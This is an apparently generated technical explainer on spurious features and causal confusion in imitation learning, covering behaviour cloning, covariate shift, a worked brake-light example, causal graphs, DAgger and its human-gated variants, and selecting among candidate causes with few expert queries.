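# Finding Spurious Features in Imitation Learning: Expert Queries, Rewards, Causal Graphs and What They Cost

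## Why demonstrations often fail to expose spurious features

In imitation learning, an agent learns to act from records of an expert's behaviour. The expert can be a person, a hand-written program or another trained network. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe the aim as approximating the expert's policy, the rule that maps what the expert observes to what it does. They call records demonstrations when they contain both the states the expert met and the actions it took there. The approach suits tasks such as driving, where good behaviour is easy to show but hard to write down as a reward.

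Behaviour cloning, the oldest form of imitation learning, treats the task as ordinary supervised prediction. Each recorded moment pairs an observation with the expert's action, and a network learns to predict the action from the observation. Once its error is low enough, the network replaces the expert and its predictions become actions.

Recordings also contain spurious features, or nuisance variables, which accompany the expert's actions without causing them. The training objective does not penalise a network for using them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studied cloned policies that rely on such features and fail once they control the system themselves. Later work took the name "causal confusion" from the paper's title, though its text mostly uses "causal misidentification". *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo,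 Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists several versions of the problem in driving and robot manipulation, and notes that each has so far needed its own fix or an available expert.

### When the learner takes over from the expert

Supervised learning normally assumes that the test data come from the same source as the training data. Behaviour cloning breaks this assumption once the learner starts acting, because each action changes what the agent observes next. The demonstrations contain states produced by the expert's actions, but in deployment the learner's own actions produce the states, and it may reach some that no demonstration contains. Statisticians call this change in the inputs covariate shift.

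*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) restates a standard bound on how much worse than the expert a policy can do. If the policy errs with probability ε on the states the expert visits, and a run lasts T steps, its total loss can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. T is squared because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps, and one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where the policy errs at every remaining step. With ε = 0.02 and T = 100, the bound is 200, but the largest possible total loss is 100, so 98% accuracy on the expert's states guarantees nothing about a run of that length.

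### A brake light in 100 frames

de Haan and colleagues illustrate causal confusion with two cloned drivers. Model A sees the windscreen and the dashboard. Model B sees the same image with the dashboard masked. Both reach a low training loss, but only B drives well, because the dashboard has an indicator that lights up when the driver brakes, and A has learned to brake when the indicator is lit.

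An invented example shows how easily this happens. In a recording of 100 frames, a pedestrian is in the road from frame 38 to frame 58. The expert takes three frames to react and keeps braking for two frames after the road clears, so the expert brakes only from frame 41 to frame 60. The indicator shows the state of the pedal in the previous frame, so it is lit from frame 42 to frame 61.

| Rule | Frames that disagree with the expert | Score on the recording | Behaviour when deployed |
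|---|---|---|---|
| Brake if the light is on | 41, 61 | 98% | Never starts to brake |
| Brake if a pedestrian is in the road | 38, 39, 40, 59, 60 | 95% | Brakes for the pedestrian |

The light rule fails completely on the road. The car starts with the light off, so the rule never brakes and the light never comes on. On the recording, the rule makes only two errors, but they occur at the only moments that required a decision, when the expert changed its action.

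Testing on held-out recordings does not help, because the light coincides with braking there too. More recordings of the same kind do not help either, because over ten such drives the light rule makes 20 errors and the pedestrian rule makes 50.

A learner with access to both features still ignores the pedestrian. The two features sort the frames into four groups. When the light is on and the pedestrian is present (frames 42 to 58), the expert always brakes, and when the light is off and the road is empty, it never does. When the light is off and the pedestrian is present (frames 38 to 41), it brakes in one frame out of four, so the best prediction is "don't brake". When the light is on and the road is empty (frames 59 to 61), it brakes in two frames out of three, so the best prediction is "brake". The most accurate rule that uses both features is therefore identical to the light rule.

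### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph makes the difference between the light and the pedestrian explicit. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, use the example of a lawn sprinkler. The season affects how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains, and both make the pavement slippery. Someone who sees that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes learns something about the season, and so about the rain, but would learn nothing about either by turning the sprinkler on by hand. The season is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables move together.

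Turning the sprinkler on by hand is an intervention, written do(X = x). An intervention sets a variable from outside, deletes the arrows leading into it, and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. The probability of a slippery pavement given that the sprinkler ran, p(s | d), therefore generally differs from the probability given that somebody turned it on by hand, p(s | do(d)).

In the 100 frames, the expert brakes in 19 of the 20 with the light on, so P(brake | light on) = 0.95, and in 1 of the 80 with the light off, so P(brake | light off) is about 0.01. Now suppose a mechanic rewires the light to a switch and flips it without regard to the pedal. An expert who watches the road still brakes in 20% of frames, whether the light is on or off. P(brake | do(light on)) and P(brake | do(light off)) are therefore both 0.20, and the light is no longer associated with braking.

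Deployment resembles the rewiring because something other than the expert now determines the light. De Haan and colleagues therefore model any shift in the states as an intervention on them. In their graph, the state at time t consists of features X₁ to Xₙ. The past, Z, consists of the previous state and action, and has arrows into every feature. An unknown subset of the features has arrows into the expert's action, A. Each feature either causes the action or does not, so there are 2ⁿ candidate graphs.

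### Features the learner sees and confounders it does not

In the braking example, the learner sees both the pedestrian and the light and must choose between them. A different problem arises when the learner's data lacks a variable that matters. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, a 2021 paper on these hidden confounders, treats the problem as orthogonal to causal confusion, which concerns nuisances in observed data.

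*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) gives a small example of the hidden kind. At a junction, an agent can take an exposed route, which succeeds only in calm weather, or a sheltered one, which succeeds three times in four whatever the weather. Nobody observes the wind. It blows a quarter of the time during recording, so both routes succeed equally often, and the expert takes whichever one it is facing. That is the sheltered route two times in three. The learner cannot see which way the expert faces, but it has a compass that shows this direction correctly in calm air and wrongly in wind.

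Following the compass predicts the expert's choice 75% of the time, while "always sheltered" predicts it 67% of the time, so an accurate imitator follows the compass. If the wind blows three quarters of the time at deployment, the compass-following policy takes the exposed route mostly when it is windy, and its success rate drops from 0.688 to 0.396. A policy that always takes the sheltered route stays at 0.75, above the expert's 0.583.

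Tagor and colleagues also prove that reweighting the recorded states cannot fix this. At each compass reading, following the compass is already the best available prediction. It remains the best under any weighting of the readings, because reweighting doesn't change the relation between reading and action.

Which of the two problems the learner faces depends on what it can observe. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) contains a version of the brake-light example in which the road hazard is the hidden common cause, making the expert brake and so turning on the indicator light. If the hazard is a pedestrian the camera can see, the learner has to ignore the light, but if a parked van hides the pedestrian, ignoring the light leaves the learner with no warning.

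Spencer and colleagues object to calling spurious features a causal problem when the learner sees everything that influences the expert. Confounding, in the strict sense, means that p(A | X) and p(A | do(X)) differ, where X is the learner's input and A is the expert's action. When X contains everything that influences the expert, the two are equal, and behaviour cloning finds the right policy if it has unlimited data covering every state and a network that can represent the expert. They attribute the failures to finite data, networks that cannot represent the expert, and feedback from actions to later inputs.

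The braking example partly supports Spencer's group. Its two yes-or-no inputs cannot represent the expert's three-frame delay. With a third input for how long the pedestrian has been present or gone, a rule that ignores the light can match the expert in all 100 frames. But the recording still contains no long stretch with a pedestrian present and the light off, which is what a hesitant learner would encounter. Spencer's group accept that hidden confounders cause failure even with unlimited data, so the dispute concerns only visible ones.

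### The diagnostic experiments of 2019

de Haan and colleagues tested whether extra information could really make a cloned policy worse. They used MountainCar, in which an underpowered car rocks back and forth to climb a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Reinforcement learning supplied the experts. The researchers then trained networks of identical architecture on the same demonstrations in two versions. In the "confounded" version the learner also saw the previous action, as an extra number in the state vector or as a small symbol drawn on the game screen. In the "original" version random noise replaced that number, and the game screens stayed as they were.

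All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out expert data. With more demonstrations, the original version approached the expert's reward. The confounded version needed many more demonstrations to do the same, or never did. In Pong, the confounded version had lower validation loss than the original but earned less reward.

Only one input differs, so the comparison is clean. It is also artificial, because the planted feature is an exact copy of the last action, which makes it an extremely easy shortcut to learn. The results show that the failure can happen but provide little evidence about how often it does.

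Spencer and colleagues later reported that repeating such experiments with stronger optimisation and different network classes gave reasonable results. With 25 expert trajectories per control benchmark, their behaviour cloning scored −107.8 on MountainCar, against −99.6 for the expert, and 3,258 on Hopper, against 3,554. Part of the 2019 gap may therefore have come from the training set-up.

De Haan's group took a more realistic case from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), in which Wang, Devin and colleagues trained driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V on 2.5 million frames. The policies took as input a view of the road ahead and a computed overhead view of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. In some versions, the overhead view also showed the car's past positions.

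| Overhead view | Position history | Held-out "perplexity" | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces direction of travel | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |
| Faces direction of travel | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Faces north | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 ± 1.14 | 2.46 ± 2.18 |
| Faces north | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 ± 0.98 | 6.60 ± 6.32 |

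The 2019 paper reproduces the two rows for the direction of travel. The figure labelled "perplexity" is really a negative log likelihood, so it can be below 1, and lower values mean better prediction of the expert. History improves the prediction but roughly halves the distance the car covers before the game has to step in, and the north-facing rows show the same pattern. The spreads for collisions are wide, so the distances are firmer evidence. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting to the expert's data, while De Haan's group call it strong evidence of causal confusion. The result alone doesn't justify that claim, because nobody intervened on the history to see which part of it the policy used.

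These results are for older networks. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* that diffusion policies, a newer type that generates actions by gradually removing noise, depend on past actions too little rather than too much. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* that longer histories do much less harm with enough data and a suitable architecture. In their view, causal confusion in diffusion policies has not yet been rigorously tested.

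Policies can also rely on spurious features other than the previous action. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) studied robot policies that take a camera image and a written instruction. In training, each of two tasks had its own camera viewpoint. When the test swapped the viewpoints, several policies carried out the task that matched the viewpoint instead of the one in the instruction. A small model called SmolVLA never did this, though larger models trained on the same demonstrations did, and replacing SmolVLA's vision-language component with another generally made it worse. The demonstrations were equally consistent with following the viewpoint and following the instruction, so which one a policy followed depended on the network being trained.

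Guo and colleagues describe a failure that no amount of data can fix. They train a small module to correct a fixed robot policy, using the difference between a human operator's action and the policy's own. If the module receives the policy's action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly. They prove that training the module is then equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch, which discards everything the original policy could do. They avoid this by withholding the policy's action from the module.

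### Matching the expert under every intervention

Does a learner need the right causal graph, or would a good enough predictor do? Proposition 1 in de Haan and colleagues gives an exact answer under strong conditions. It describes expert and learner each by a functional causal model, that is, a graph together with a function that computes every variable from its parents and some noise. The expert has graph G\* and the learner has graph Ĝ, both of the form given above. The proposition also assumes faithfulness: every independence in the data follows from the graph, so that no arrow is present without leaving a trace. Then:

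If p(A | do(X)) is the same under both models for every X and every A, then Ĝ = G\*.

The proof relies on the fact that setting the features from outside cuts the arrows that lead into them from the past, so only a direct arrow can still connect a feature to the action. By faithfulness, a feature is then independent of the action exactly when that arrow is missing. Two models that make the same predictions under every intervention have the same features independent of the action, so they have the same arrows and therefore the same graph. In the braking example, a model with an arrow from light to brake must predict some difference in braking between do(light on) and do(light off). The expert brakes in 20% of frames either way, so that model is wrong.

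The condition requires exact agreement under every possible intervention, so the proposition does not cover a policy that agrees only approximately, or only in the situations it will meet. It also does not quantify the harm from one superfluous arrow. A policy with the right graph can still act badly, for example by attending to the pedestrian but braking too late. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) contains a broader result that allows some error. Any agent that keeps its regret, the shortfall from the best possible performance, within a bound across a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process behind its data. That model approaches the true one as the agent approaches optimal performance.

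### Why passive causal discovery failed on MountainCar

Some statistical methods recover causal graphs from recorded data alone, so they could be applied to demonstrations. The best-known, the PC algorithm, tests which variables are independent of each other given some set of other variables, and keeps the graphs consistent with the results. In the graph above, a feature Xᵢ causes the action if and only if it still carries information about the action once the past Z is known.

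de Haan and colleagues ran this test on the confounded MountainCar data. They measured mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another.

| Feature | Bits about the action | Bits about the action once the past is known |
|---|---|---|
| X₀ (cause) | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| X₁ (cause) | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| X₂ (previous action, nuisance) | 0.654 | 0.027 |

The middle column shows that plain correlation is no guide to the causes, because the nuisance outranks one of the two true causes. The right-hand column is worse, because all three values are close to zero and the test would conclude that nothing in the state causes the expert's action. The nuisance still scores higher than both true causes, even though its value can only be estimation error, since the previous action is part of Z and cannot add anything to it.

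The collapse happens because the dynamics are deterministic. The car's position and velocity follow exactly from its previous position, velocity and push. Once these are known, the present state adds no information about the expert's action, even though the expert looks at nothing else. The data therefore contain an independence that the graph does not imply, which violates faithfulness.

The numbers come from one small task, but the argument applies to any feature that the past fully determines. For example, a robot's goal may govern every action, but a passive test would discard it because it stays fixed for the whole run. A passive test is more likely to detect the influence of features that are partly random. Earlier frames don't predict a pedestrian who steps out without warning, so the test might detect the driver's response.

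### Information that can break the tie

If the expert is still available, they can be asked what to do in a situation that separates the two features. Shown a pedestrian in the road and an unlit indicator, the driver says "brake", which rules out the light rule. Rewards from the environment can rule it out without the driver, because a policy that follows the light rule earns a lower return, the sum of its rewards over a run, as soon as it meets a pedestrian. An engineer who knows how the indicator is wired can supply the causal graph, or the relevant part of it. When hidden variables cause the problem, some methods replace the graph with assumptions about those variables, for example that their influence fades after a known number of steps. An experimenter who controls the starting state can add the randomness that deterministic dynamics lack. Methods that use only the recordings have to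 assume something about which features are likely to be spurious, unless the recordings contain more than states and actions. *GABRIL* (2025), for instance, uses records of where a human looked, on the assumption that a driver looks at the pedestrian rather than the dashboard.

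## Having the expert label the states the learner reaches

If the expert is still available, the learner can drive while the expert labels each moment with the action they would have taken. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. DAgger can stop a policy from relying on spurious features, though it doesn't try to identify them.

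1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy trains on the recording, as in behaviour cloning.
2. The current policy performs the task. For every state it reaches, the expert supplies the action it would take there, but the policy stays in control.
3. These new pairs of state and expert action join all the earlier ones.
4. A new policy trains on the whole collection, and the process returns to step 2.
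5. After N rounds, the designer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In an optional variant, the expert also takes control for part of each early round, because early policies make many mistakes that can fill the dataset with states later policies never visit.

The T²ε bound for behaviour cloning is tight, because on some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T. Ross and colleagues prove a bound that can be much lower for a policy that errs with probability ε on the states it reaches itself. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The policy's total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most uTε. To prove this, they consider runs in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert for the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes a single action, which is wrong with probability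 ε and, if wrong, adds at most u to the total cost. It takes T such moves to go from a run controlled entirely by the expert to one controlled entirely by the learner. If the cost is the number of disagreements with the expert, u is 1, so ε = 0.02 and T = 100 give a bound of 2 instead of 200.

DAgger's guarantee has the same form. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of its policies exceeds the expert's cost by no more than uTε_N plus a constant, where ε_N is the average error of the best single policy on the states from all N rounds. If mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over cloning disappears. If no policy available to the learner can match the expert on those states, ε_N stays high no matter how many rounds are run. The proof also requires training to be "no-regret", a property that strongly convex losses guarantee and deep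 networks generally lack.

### The brake light again

The 100-frame recording from the braking example shows how the extra labels work. Suppose the learner drives in a simulator and the pedestrian is again in the road from frame 38 to frame 58. The expert labels every frame with its usual delays, so it labels frames 41 to 60 "brake". The table gives the number of frames labeled "brake" in each situation as the dataset grows.

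| Light | Pedestrian | Expert's recording | After the learner's first drive | After its second drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Present | 17 of 17 | 17 of 17 | 35 of 37 |
| Off | Present | 1 of 4 | 19 of 25 | 19 of 26 |
| On | Absent | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 4 of 45 |
| Off | Absent | 0 of 76 | 2 of 155 | 2 of 192 |

On its first drive, the learner follows the light rule and never brakes, so the expert's labels now include 18 frames where the light is off but the right action is to brake for a pedestrian. These labels change the best prediction in that situation to "brake".

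The new policy brakes if it detects a pedestrian or a lit indicator. Braking turns the indicator on, so once the car brakes for a pedestrian, it keeps braking after the pedestrian has left. On the second drive, it brakes from frame 38 to the end. The expert labels 40 of the 42 frames after the road clears as "don't brake", and the most accurate rule is now to brake exactly when a pedestrian is present.

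The correlation broke because the learner's pedal, instead of the expert's, now controlled the light, so nobody had to identify the light as a nuisance variable.

Ross and colleagues found a similar pattern in two video games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person supplied steering labels for a linear controller. Extra laps by the expert did not help the cloned controller, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 labelled frames each, DAgger's controller no longer fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The cloned player often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger's player learned to free itself and covered about 3,000 units of stages whose average length is 4,200 to 4,300 units.

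Those comparisons don't show whether the benefit comes from which states are labeled or from the number of labels. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) tests the two separately with a robot that retrieves objects from a pile. With 26,373 labels on the teacher's states, the robot succeeded in 66.7% of 511 test scenes. With the same number of labels in the DAgger condition, which covers the learner's states, it succeeded in 87.8%. Increasing the labels on the teacher's states to 111,555 raised success only to 78.8%. Most of the gain from DAgger came in the first round. The next two rounds added about two percentage points each, with confidence intervals that include zero.

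### Mistaking one's own action for evidence

DAgger was developed to deal with unfamiliar states. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) proposes a similar training scheme for a different problem, in which the expert knows something the learner cannot observe.

In their smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time. A sequence model, which predicts each item in a sequence from the items before it, trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside. It learns to correctly predict that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

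When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random, conditions on the choice as if the informed expert had made it, and predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. The location of the prize is an unobserved confounder, because it affects both the expert's choice and the contents of the opened box. The remedy is to treat the model's own choice as an intervention, do(A = a), which carries no information about where the prize is.

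Over many steps, self-delusion can stop a model from learning from failure. In a second example, the expert faces five slot machines and picks the best one with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. If an imitator plays machine 3 and loses, the loss cuts the odds that machine 3 rather than machine 1 is the best to a third of what they were. But if the imitator counts its own choice as the expert's, that choice multiplies the odds by six, so a losing play doubles them overall. Imitators that made this mistake settled on a wrong machine in two of three sample runs of 20 plays. Imitators that treated their past plays as interventions found the best machine in all three.

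Ortega and colleagues use two teaching signals to train a model that avoids the delusion. The factual signal applies to observations. The model predicts what the environment will do next, and the training loss compares the prediction with what happened. The counterfactual signal applies to actions. The model predicts the expert's action, then samples and takes its own. The expert reveals what it would have done at that point, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that action. The next step continues from the model's action, so the model learns to predict what an informed expert would do after a history of uninformed choices.

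Recordings can supply the factual signal but not the counterfactual one, because once the model's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have followed. Switching to another recording that starts with the model's action does not help, because the prize may have been in the other box in that recording. Even a dataset with every possible sequence has this problem. Someone who knows the value of the hidden variable has to give the correct action for the situation the model is in, unless the designer is willing to make assumptions about that variable.

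Ortega and colleagues note the resemblance to DAgger, but point out that DAgger's advantage over cloning shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, while no amount of data or choice of network removes the bias from a hidden variable. That bias matters less when the observations soon reveal the variable's value. They apply the same reasoning to language models, treating the model's own words as actions and the user's words as observations. A model that does not separate the two can take a menu it has just invented as evidence of what the restaurant serves.

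### The case for covariate shift

In the brake-light example, DAgger repaired the policy without a causal graph and without identifying the nuisance feature. This is good support for Spencer and colleagues' view that causal confusion with visible features is covariate shift driven by feedback. In their account, a policy that relies on its last action makes few errors on the expert's states, but each error feeds into the next input and makes another more likely. Hiding the previous action is not always an option, since smooth control may depend on it.

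They divide imitation problems into three regimes. A policy class here means all the policies that the learner's network can represent.

| Regime | Expert within the learner's policy class? | Expert visits all the states the learner reaches? | What keeps errors from compounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Behaviour cloning with enough data |
| "Goldilocks" | No | Yes, if only rarely | Demonstrations and a simulator |
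| Hard | No | No | Asking the expert again |

The standard benchmarks, they argue, fall into the easy regime, which would explain why their own cloned policies did so well on them.

In the Goldilocks regime, a simulator can replace the expert. Spencer and colleagues run the current policy in the simulator, estimate how much more often it visits each state than the expert did, and weight the recorded examples by that ratio. They then retrain and repeat. They call this family of methods ALICE. If the weighted error is ε and the error in the estimated ratios is γ, the learner does worse than the expert by at most Tu(ε + γ), a bound that grows linearly with T, like DAgger's. The benchmarks were so easy that ALICE had little room to improve on behaviour cloning, so the support for it is mainly theoretical.

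A simulator can show which states the learner reaches, but it can't supply expert answers missing from the recordings. On the brake-light learner's first drive, a pedestrian is in the road and the light is off in 21 frames, compared with 4 in the recording. Reweighting the recording to match would give each of those 4 frames a weight of 5.25. The expert brakes in only one of them, so the best prediction remains "don't brake" at any weight. The recording has no frame in which a pedestrian has been in the road for ten frames and the light is still off, which puts the example in the hard regime. It would move to the Goldilocks regime if the expert sometimes released the pedal briefly with the pedestrian still there and then braked again.

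A causal account adds other ways to get the missing data. The indicator only has to be set by something other than the expert's pedal, so an engineer could switch it on and off at random while the expert drives. The recording would then contain many frames with a pedestrian, an unlit indicator and a braking expert, without the learner ever having to drive. Knowing that the task is to choose among a few candidate causes can also reduce the number of labels needed. Spencer and colleagues accept that the method of de Haan's group, which also needs the expert, can be much more sample-efficient than DAgger. When the expert acts on something the learner cannot observe, as in the prize example, covering more states is not enough. For visible features, the two accounts are largely compatible and differ mostly over which remedy takes less effort.

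### What human corrections cost

DAgger needs an expert throughout training, and the labelling is hard. To label the learner's driving, the expert has to make steering motions without feeling the car respond, often in situations that a competent driver would never get into. DAgger also requires letting a partly trained policy control a real machine.

Many robotics projects therefore let the person take over. In HG-DAgger, the "human-gated" version, the executed action is g·π_H + (1 − g)·π_θ, where π_H is the person's policy, π_θ is the robot's, and g is 1 while the person intervenes and 0 otherwise. Taking over is safer and more natural than labelling, but it can weaken the effect that makes DAgger useful against spurious features. Suppose a supervisor takes over from the light-following car at frame 45, when the light is off, and brakes. From frame 46 the light is on again, because it now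 follows the supervisor's pedal. If the dataset keeps only the frames under human control, the takeover adds one frame that separates the pedestrian from the light, where full labelling added 18. It takes three such takeovers to change the prediction to "brake".

Real supervisors also tend to act late. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot arm in 24 training runs across three tasks. The researchers judged each action using a separately trained policy's value function, which estimates future success. The robot's individual actions looked about as good just before a takeover as at other times, but takeovers followed stretches in which progress had stalled or reversed. By the same measure, the corrections were worse than ordinary human demonstrations. At the corrected states, the learner's final policy preferred actions with higher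 estimated value than the corrections, partly because the people and the policy had settled on different workable strategies, such as grasping from the left or from the right.

One practical way to deal with late interventions is to rewind the robot. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes a robot that stores its states from the last five seconds. When the operator decides to intervene, they choose one of these states and the robot returns to it, so the correction can start before the error has grown.

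The skill of the person giving corrections also matters. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, compared HG-DAgger with a system that mixes the operator's commands with the robot's own during a correction. When two of the researchers supplied the corrections, mixing raised success on two real tasks by at least 30 percentage points over HG-DAgger. Both methods improved the robot less with data from 14 novices than with the researchers' data. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) rejects interactive imitation for road vehicles because it works well only with consistent interventions, which average drivers cannot be expected to provide.

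Studies differ on whether supervising the learner takes less human time than recording demonstrations. In *VR-DAgger* (2026), an operator who watched whole runs and took over when needed spent 17 to 21 seconds per trajectory on three simple tasks. Reviewing only two-second clips, selected because the policy was uncertain, reduced this to between 10 and 13 seconds, still slightly more than a plain demonstration took. In *Zetta-RSR* (2026), supervision took far less time than demonstration. Two operators needed 64 person-hours to record 600 demonstrations, or 6.4 minutes each, while one person supervising four robots at once collected 600 trajectories in 6 to 8.5 hours, less than a minute each. The demonstration figure includes preparation, resets and breaks, and much of the saving comes from watching four robots together. *ASkDAgger* (2025) also finds that setting up, executing and resetting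 the task take a large share of the time, so counting labels alone understates the time required.

### A correction module that cancels the policy it should correct

How a method uses corrections can matter as much as how many it receives. For example, Guo and colleagues train a small correction module on operator takeovers. The robot executes b + Δ, where b is the fixed robot policy's action and Δ is the module's output. They train Δ to match h − b, where h is the operator's action.

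Their theorem concerns a module that receives b along with the camera images and the robot's state. The module's error is Δ − (h − b), which equals f − h if f is defined as b + Δ. Because b is one of the inputs, every function Δ of those inputs corresponds to exactly one function f of the same inputs, with the same loss. Choosing the best Δ is therefore the same problem as choosing the best f to predict the operator's action h directly, which is behaviour cloning. The module has to learn that whole action from a handful of takeovers, which happen exactly when the much larger policy has failed.

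Guo and colleagues give the module only the size of the policy's intended movement instead of b. The theorem implies a limit to this fix. If the base policy is deterministic and the instruction is fixed, b is a function of the images and robot state that the module still receives, so a module with unlimited capacity could compute b and cancel it anyway. In practice, the module is probably too small to reproduce the large policy.

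The ablation supports the fix. The base policy succeeded in 57.5% of trials on a simulated task of placing a thermal pad. Adding the module raised the success rate to 95.0%, but the rate fell to 40.0% when the module received the base action as input.

A real robot had to insert three kinds of plug into a power strip. The base policy, trained on five hours of demonstrations, succeeded in 10.0% of trials. Two hours of human takeovers raised the rate to 53.3%. With the same amount of human effort, HG-DAgger reached 20.0%, and HIL-SERL, a reinforcement learning method that also uses human data, reached 3.3%. Each method had only 30 trials, ten per plug, so the exact rates are uncertain, though 16 successes against HG-DAgger's 6 is a large gap. The comparison does not isolate causal confusion, because the methods also differ in what they train and how they build their labels.

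One of those differences concerns another spurious feature, the operators' slowness near the socket. They slow down because remote control is difficult, and a module trained on their raw commands copies the slowness. Guo and colleagues therefore keep the operator's path but change its speed to match the base policy's. Without this step, the success rate on the pad task fell from 95.0% to 77.5%.

### Experts that are programs

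A program can label millions of states, which removes most of the human work but not always all of it. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) used a scripted expert to correct failed runs, after one person had marked by hand where each of 1,500 episodes went wrong.

Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, fully automated the labelling for a drone flying between waypoints in simulated forests. The expert was a planner with a full map of the trees, and the policy had a forward-facing camera. After behavioural cloning on about 5.5 million frames, the policy predicted the expert's velocity on held-out flights with a median error of 0.02 m/s but completed none of its 60 missions.

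To find out why, Lee replaced one input at a time with its value from another frame and measured how much the commanded velocity changed. For comparison, the correct commands for two random frames differ by a median of 1.13 m/s.

| Policy | Last command swapped | Measured velocity swapped | Image swapped | Goal swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned, all inputs | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Cloned, last command hidden | – | 1.17 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
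| DAgger, one round | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| DAgger, three rounds, both hidden | – | – | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The first policy mostly repeated its last command and ignored the camera. When Lee hid the last command, the policy instead copied the drone's measured velocity, which carried nearly the same information, and it too failed every mission. With both inputs hidden, and after three rounds of DAgger, the policy responded to the image and the goal, but its median error on expert frames rose to 0.31 m/s. The last command still had some influence because a separate forecasting network received it. Removing a suspected nuisance input is therefore a poor test of whether the policy has stopped relying on that information, unless someone also checks the remaining inputs.

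DAgger produced the first successes, completing 38 of 180 missions (21.1%) after one round. The rate fell to 12.8% after a second round of 201 labelled flights, and four variants of a third round reached between 11.1% and 15.6%. Lee trained each version only once, so part of the variation may be chance, but the results show no steady improvement. The policy's error on its own states stayed near 0.5 m/s from round to round, so ε_N in the DAgger bound was not small.

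A likely contributor is that the planner labels each state using the full map, including trees outside the camera's 73-degree view. Only 3.7% of frames from the expert's own held-out flights called for movement in a direction the camera could not see, compared with 34% on the states that the first DAgger policy reached. In those states, the right action can depend on something hidden from the learner, and the learner cannot get that information from more of the same planner's labels. Lee later added a hand-written safety layer that keeps nearby obstacles in memory for 15 seconds and overrides dangerous commands. This raised the first DAgger policy's success rate from 21.1% to 52.2% without retraining.

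The labels were easy to get, but the flights were still not safe. In the first round of data collection, 28 of the 201 flights crashed, even though the planner took over whenever a safety check failed. In a simulator, a crash wastes only computing time.

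## Using a few expert queries to choose among candidate causes

DAgger trains a policy on the expert's answers, so it needs enough of them to teach the policy how to act. De Haan and colleagues instead use the recording to train a policy for every possible set of causes, then ask the expert just enough to decide which policy to keep.

The brake-light example shows how few queries this choice can take. It has two features, so there are four candidate policies, one for each subset of the features. Each policy predicts braking only from the frequencies of its own features in the 100-frame recording. Suppose the designer shows the expert one new situation, in which a pedestrian has been in the road for ten frames and the light is off, and the expert answers "brake".

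| Features the policy sees | Probability it gives to "brake" | Loss (−ln of that probability) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Light only | 0.01 | 4.38 |
| Both | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Pedestrian only | 0.86 | 0.15 |

One expert answer is enough to strongly favor the pedestrian-only policy, whereas DAgger used 200 labels from two drives. The policy had already learned to brake for pedestrians from the recording, so the only thing missing was a reason to prefer it to the light rule.

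### One network that holds every policy

For n features, a mask G describes each of the 2ⁿ candidate graphs as a list of n ones and zeros, in which 1 means "cause". MountainCar with the previous action added has three features and eight graphs. Hopper has 14 features, three of them past actions, and therefore 16,384 graphs, too many for a separate network each. de Haan and colleagues train a single network f for all of them:

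π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

The symbol ⊙ means that each feature is multiplied by its entry in the mask, which sets the hidden features to zero. The square brackets append the mask to the input. In MountainCar, suppose the position is −0.4, the velocity is 0.03 and the previous action is 2 (push right). Under the mask 110, which hides the previous action, the network receives (−0.4, 0.03, 0, 1, 1, 0). Without the last three numbers, a hidden previous action would look the same as "push left", which is also coded as 0.

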